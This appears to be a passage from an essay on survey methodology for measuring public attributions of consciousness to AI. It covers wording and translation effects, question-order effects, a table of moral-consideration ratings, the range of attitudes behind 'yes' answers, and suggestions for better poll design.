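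The difference between the machines may also have affected the answers. Jimmy was a robot with a body and a visible task, whereas "AI system" probably made many people in 2024 think of a chatbot. People may also be readier to attribute experience to a robot in a story than to a real product. The two studies used different scales as well. Participants in the later one gave a probability, and someone who simply saw no evidence of experience in AI could enter zero.

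Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking the same people about Jimmy and a chatbot that can identify colours in photographs. They would ask whether each machine sees red and whether it has subjective experience as defined. If people said that both machines saw red but neither had subjective experience, the wording would explain the puzzle. If they said that Jimmy had subjective experience and the chatbot didn't, the type of machine would be a better explanation.

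### Comparing groups and years

Colombatto and Fleming conclude that the public and experts disagree, because experts think it highly unlikely that large language models are conscious. But the study's scoring would probably put many of those experts in the two-thirds too. Dreksler and colleagues make a fairer comparison because they gave AI researchers and the public the same questions and definition. Still, if the two groups understood the definition differently, similar estimates could hide a disagreement.

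Comparisons between countries also depend on translation. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74 per cent of 1,736 people in Poland attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 100, and describes this as close to the American result. However, the Polish adjective *świadomy* means both "conscious" and "aware", two words that English speakers don't treat alike.

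*Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four experiments with 719 people in the UK. Participants read about humans and machines that were more or less sensitive to their surroundings. The more sensitive the human or machine was, the more aware participants considered it. But when they rated awareness and consciousness together, they judged the most sensitive machines to be less aware than equally sensitive humans. Perhaps people understand "aware" as having information about one's surroundings, but think of something more when they see it beside "conscious". Whatever the reason, adding one question to a survey can change the answers to another.

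Trends across surveys have a similar problem, because the meaning of a word can change between surveys. *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions* (Comșa, 2026) argues that using the vocabulary of human consciousness for AI can alter the concepts behind it. Something like this has already happened to "memory", since we say that a laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory without meaning that it remembers events as people do.

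The 2024 figures for intelligence and emotions show how large the effect could be. Suppose that a share m of the public takes "conscious" to mean intelligent and everyone else takes it to mean having emotions. If people's readings are unrelated to their opinions about AI, the share who say that some AI system is conscious will be

0.59m + 0.05(1 − m)

If m rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the share who say yes rises from 16 to 27 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind about what AI can do or feel.

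The systems also change. The name "ChatGPT" covered different models in 2023 and 2026, so an increase could reflect better models rather than a change in how people think about machines. What chatbots say about themselves may also affect public opinion. A Gemini model denied being conscious when Comșa asked it in March 2026, and she thinks such answers very likely result from how developers train their models. If developers changed that training, public opinion might change too.

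Pollsters could look for changes in meaning by repeating an old question word for word. The story about Jimmy would suit this purpose because the machine it describes is the same as in 2010. If people became more willing to say that Jimmy is conscious, the change would have to be in how they use the word "conscious" or how they think about machines.

### Would it be better to ask about pain and pleasure?

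Questions about pain and pleasure use words everyone knows and seem closer to what matters morally. As Peters notes, someone can look at a white wall without finding it pleasant or unpleasant, so a being could be conscious without ever suffering. But people often confuse consciousness with the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. If they think a chatbot is conscious and assume it can therefore suffer, they may want to protect it.

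Dreksler and colleagues asked people to rate how much each of eight capacities contributes to a being deserving at least some moral consideration, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). The table shows the average ratings for six of the capacities.

| Capacity | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 2.87 | 2.90 |
| Emotions | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| Valenced experience | 2.76 | 2.93 |
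| Perception and awareness | 2.67 | 1.92 |
| Subjective experience | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Intelligence | 2.35 | 1.58 |

The AI researchers rated valenced (pleasant or unpleasant) experience a point higher than perception. The public rated the two almost equally and gave self-awareness the highest score. So a question about pain and pleasure is closer to the researchers' moral concerns, but it would miss much of what the public cares about. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot cannot suffer might still object to deleting it if she thinks it is aware of itself.

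The meaning of "pain" is also unclear. Reuter reviews evidence on unfelt pains which suggests that people often think of pain as a condition of the body. If they do, they may deny that a chatbot feels pain simply because it has no body to injure. They might answer differently about distress or fear, which do not obviously require an injury. If pollsters want to know whether people think AI can suffer, asking about unpleasant states is safer than asking only whether it is conscious, but "distress" is probably a better word than "pain". Such questions would not replace one about seeing or hearing.

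### Do people mean what they say?

Even if everyone understood a question the same way, their answers could reflect different attitudes. Peters describes ten attitudes, roughly in order of commitment, that could lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious. Three involve saying it without treating it as true. A company may market its chatbot as caring while denying elsewhere that it has feelings, a survey participant may give the answer that seems expected, and a fan of AI may say it to show loyalty to other fans. Other people are more committed to the statement but don't quite believe it. They may imagine that a companion chatbot has feelings because this makes the conversation more enjoyable, or treat it as conscious in case it is.

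Some people do believe that chatbots are conscious, to different degrees. One person may sincerely say so while her automatic reactions suggest that she doesn't believe it. Another may believe it firmly but be ready to change her mind if the evidence changes, while a third may ignore the evidence out of wishful thinking. Peters's last two categories are delusions, such as a user's unshakeable conviction that a chatbot loves him or is a god.

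Peters doesn't estimate how common each attitude is. People are unlikely to pretend for commercial reasons in an anonymous survey, but they could quite plausibly give the answer they think is expected. Peters suggests that this produces extra yes answers, but it could also produce extra no answers, since experts and many chatbots deny that chatbots are conscious. He sets careless answers aside, but they matter when researchers treat every answer above 1 as attributing some consciousness, because a random click on a scale from 1 to 100 would count 99 times out of 100.

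There is some evidence that people mean what they say in these surveys. Comșa reports that in the 2024 study, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT seemed less willing to follow its advice. People who were only playing along would have had no obvious reason to treat the advice differently. But surveys can miss some attitudes. Peters points out that someone may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it.

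### Asking better questions

Pollsters should ask about particular states, such as whether a chatbot notices things, sees colours, is aware of itself or can be distressed. The accountant could then say everything she believes. Because one question can affect the answer to another, pollsters should ask the questions in random order and ask some participants only one. They should also ask separately how likely it is that the chatbot has a state and, if it does, to what degree. Otherwise, an answer of 10 out of 100 could mean either a small chance or a small amount.

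Survey answers about AI are easier to interpret when people also judge other things for comparison. Comșa cites a 2023 study in which most participants attributed at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner, which suggests that people need very little reason to choose "at least some". Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had people judge several kinds of AI alongside other beings, and found that people considered a self-driving car as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. A survey on consciousness might include a thermostat, an ant, a dog and a person in dreamless sleep, who would help to identify participants who use "conscious" to mean "awake".

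To test whether the wording matters, researchers should also randomly assign people to questions that use "conscious", "aware" or a full definition. If the results differ, a single headline figure would be misleading. To find out how seriously people mean their answers, researchers could ask about consequences, such as whether deleting the chatbot would harm it. They could also ask whether people think the chatbot is conscious or would only treat it as conscious to be safe.

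Finally, some participants should explain their answers in their own words. In Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), people could comment after saying whether they considered AI a friend. One wrote that AI understands them, then mentioned its help with e-mails, a CV and job applications, which suggests that they were thinking at least partly of its usefulness. Another trusted AI because "he's completely aware of who I am". That could mean that the chatbot has a mind that knows this person, or that it has stored a lot of information about them. An interviewer could find out which they meant by asking whether a detailed medical file is aware of them in the same way.
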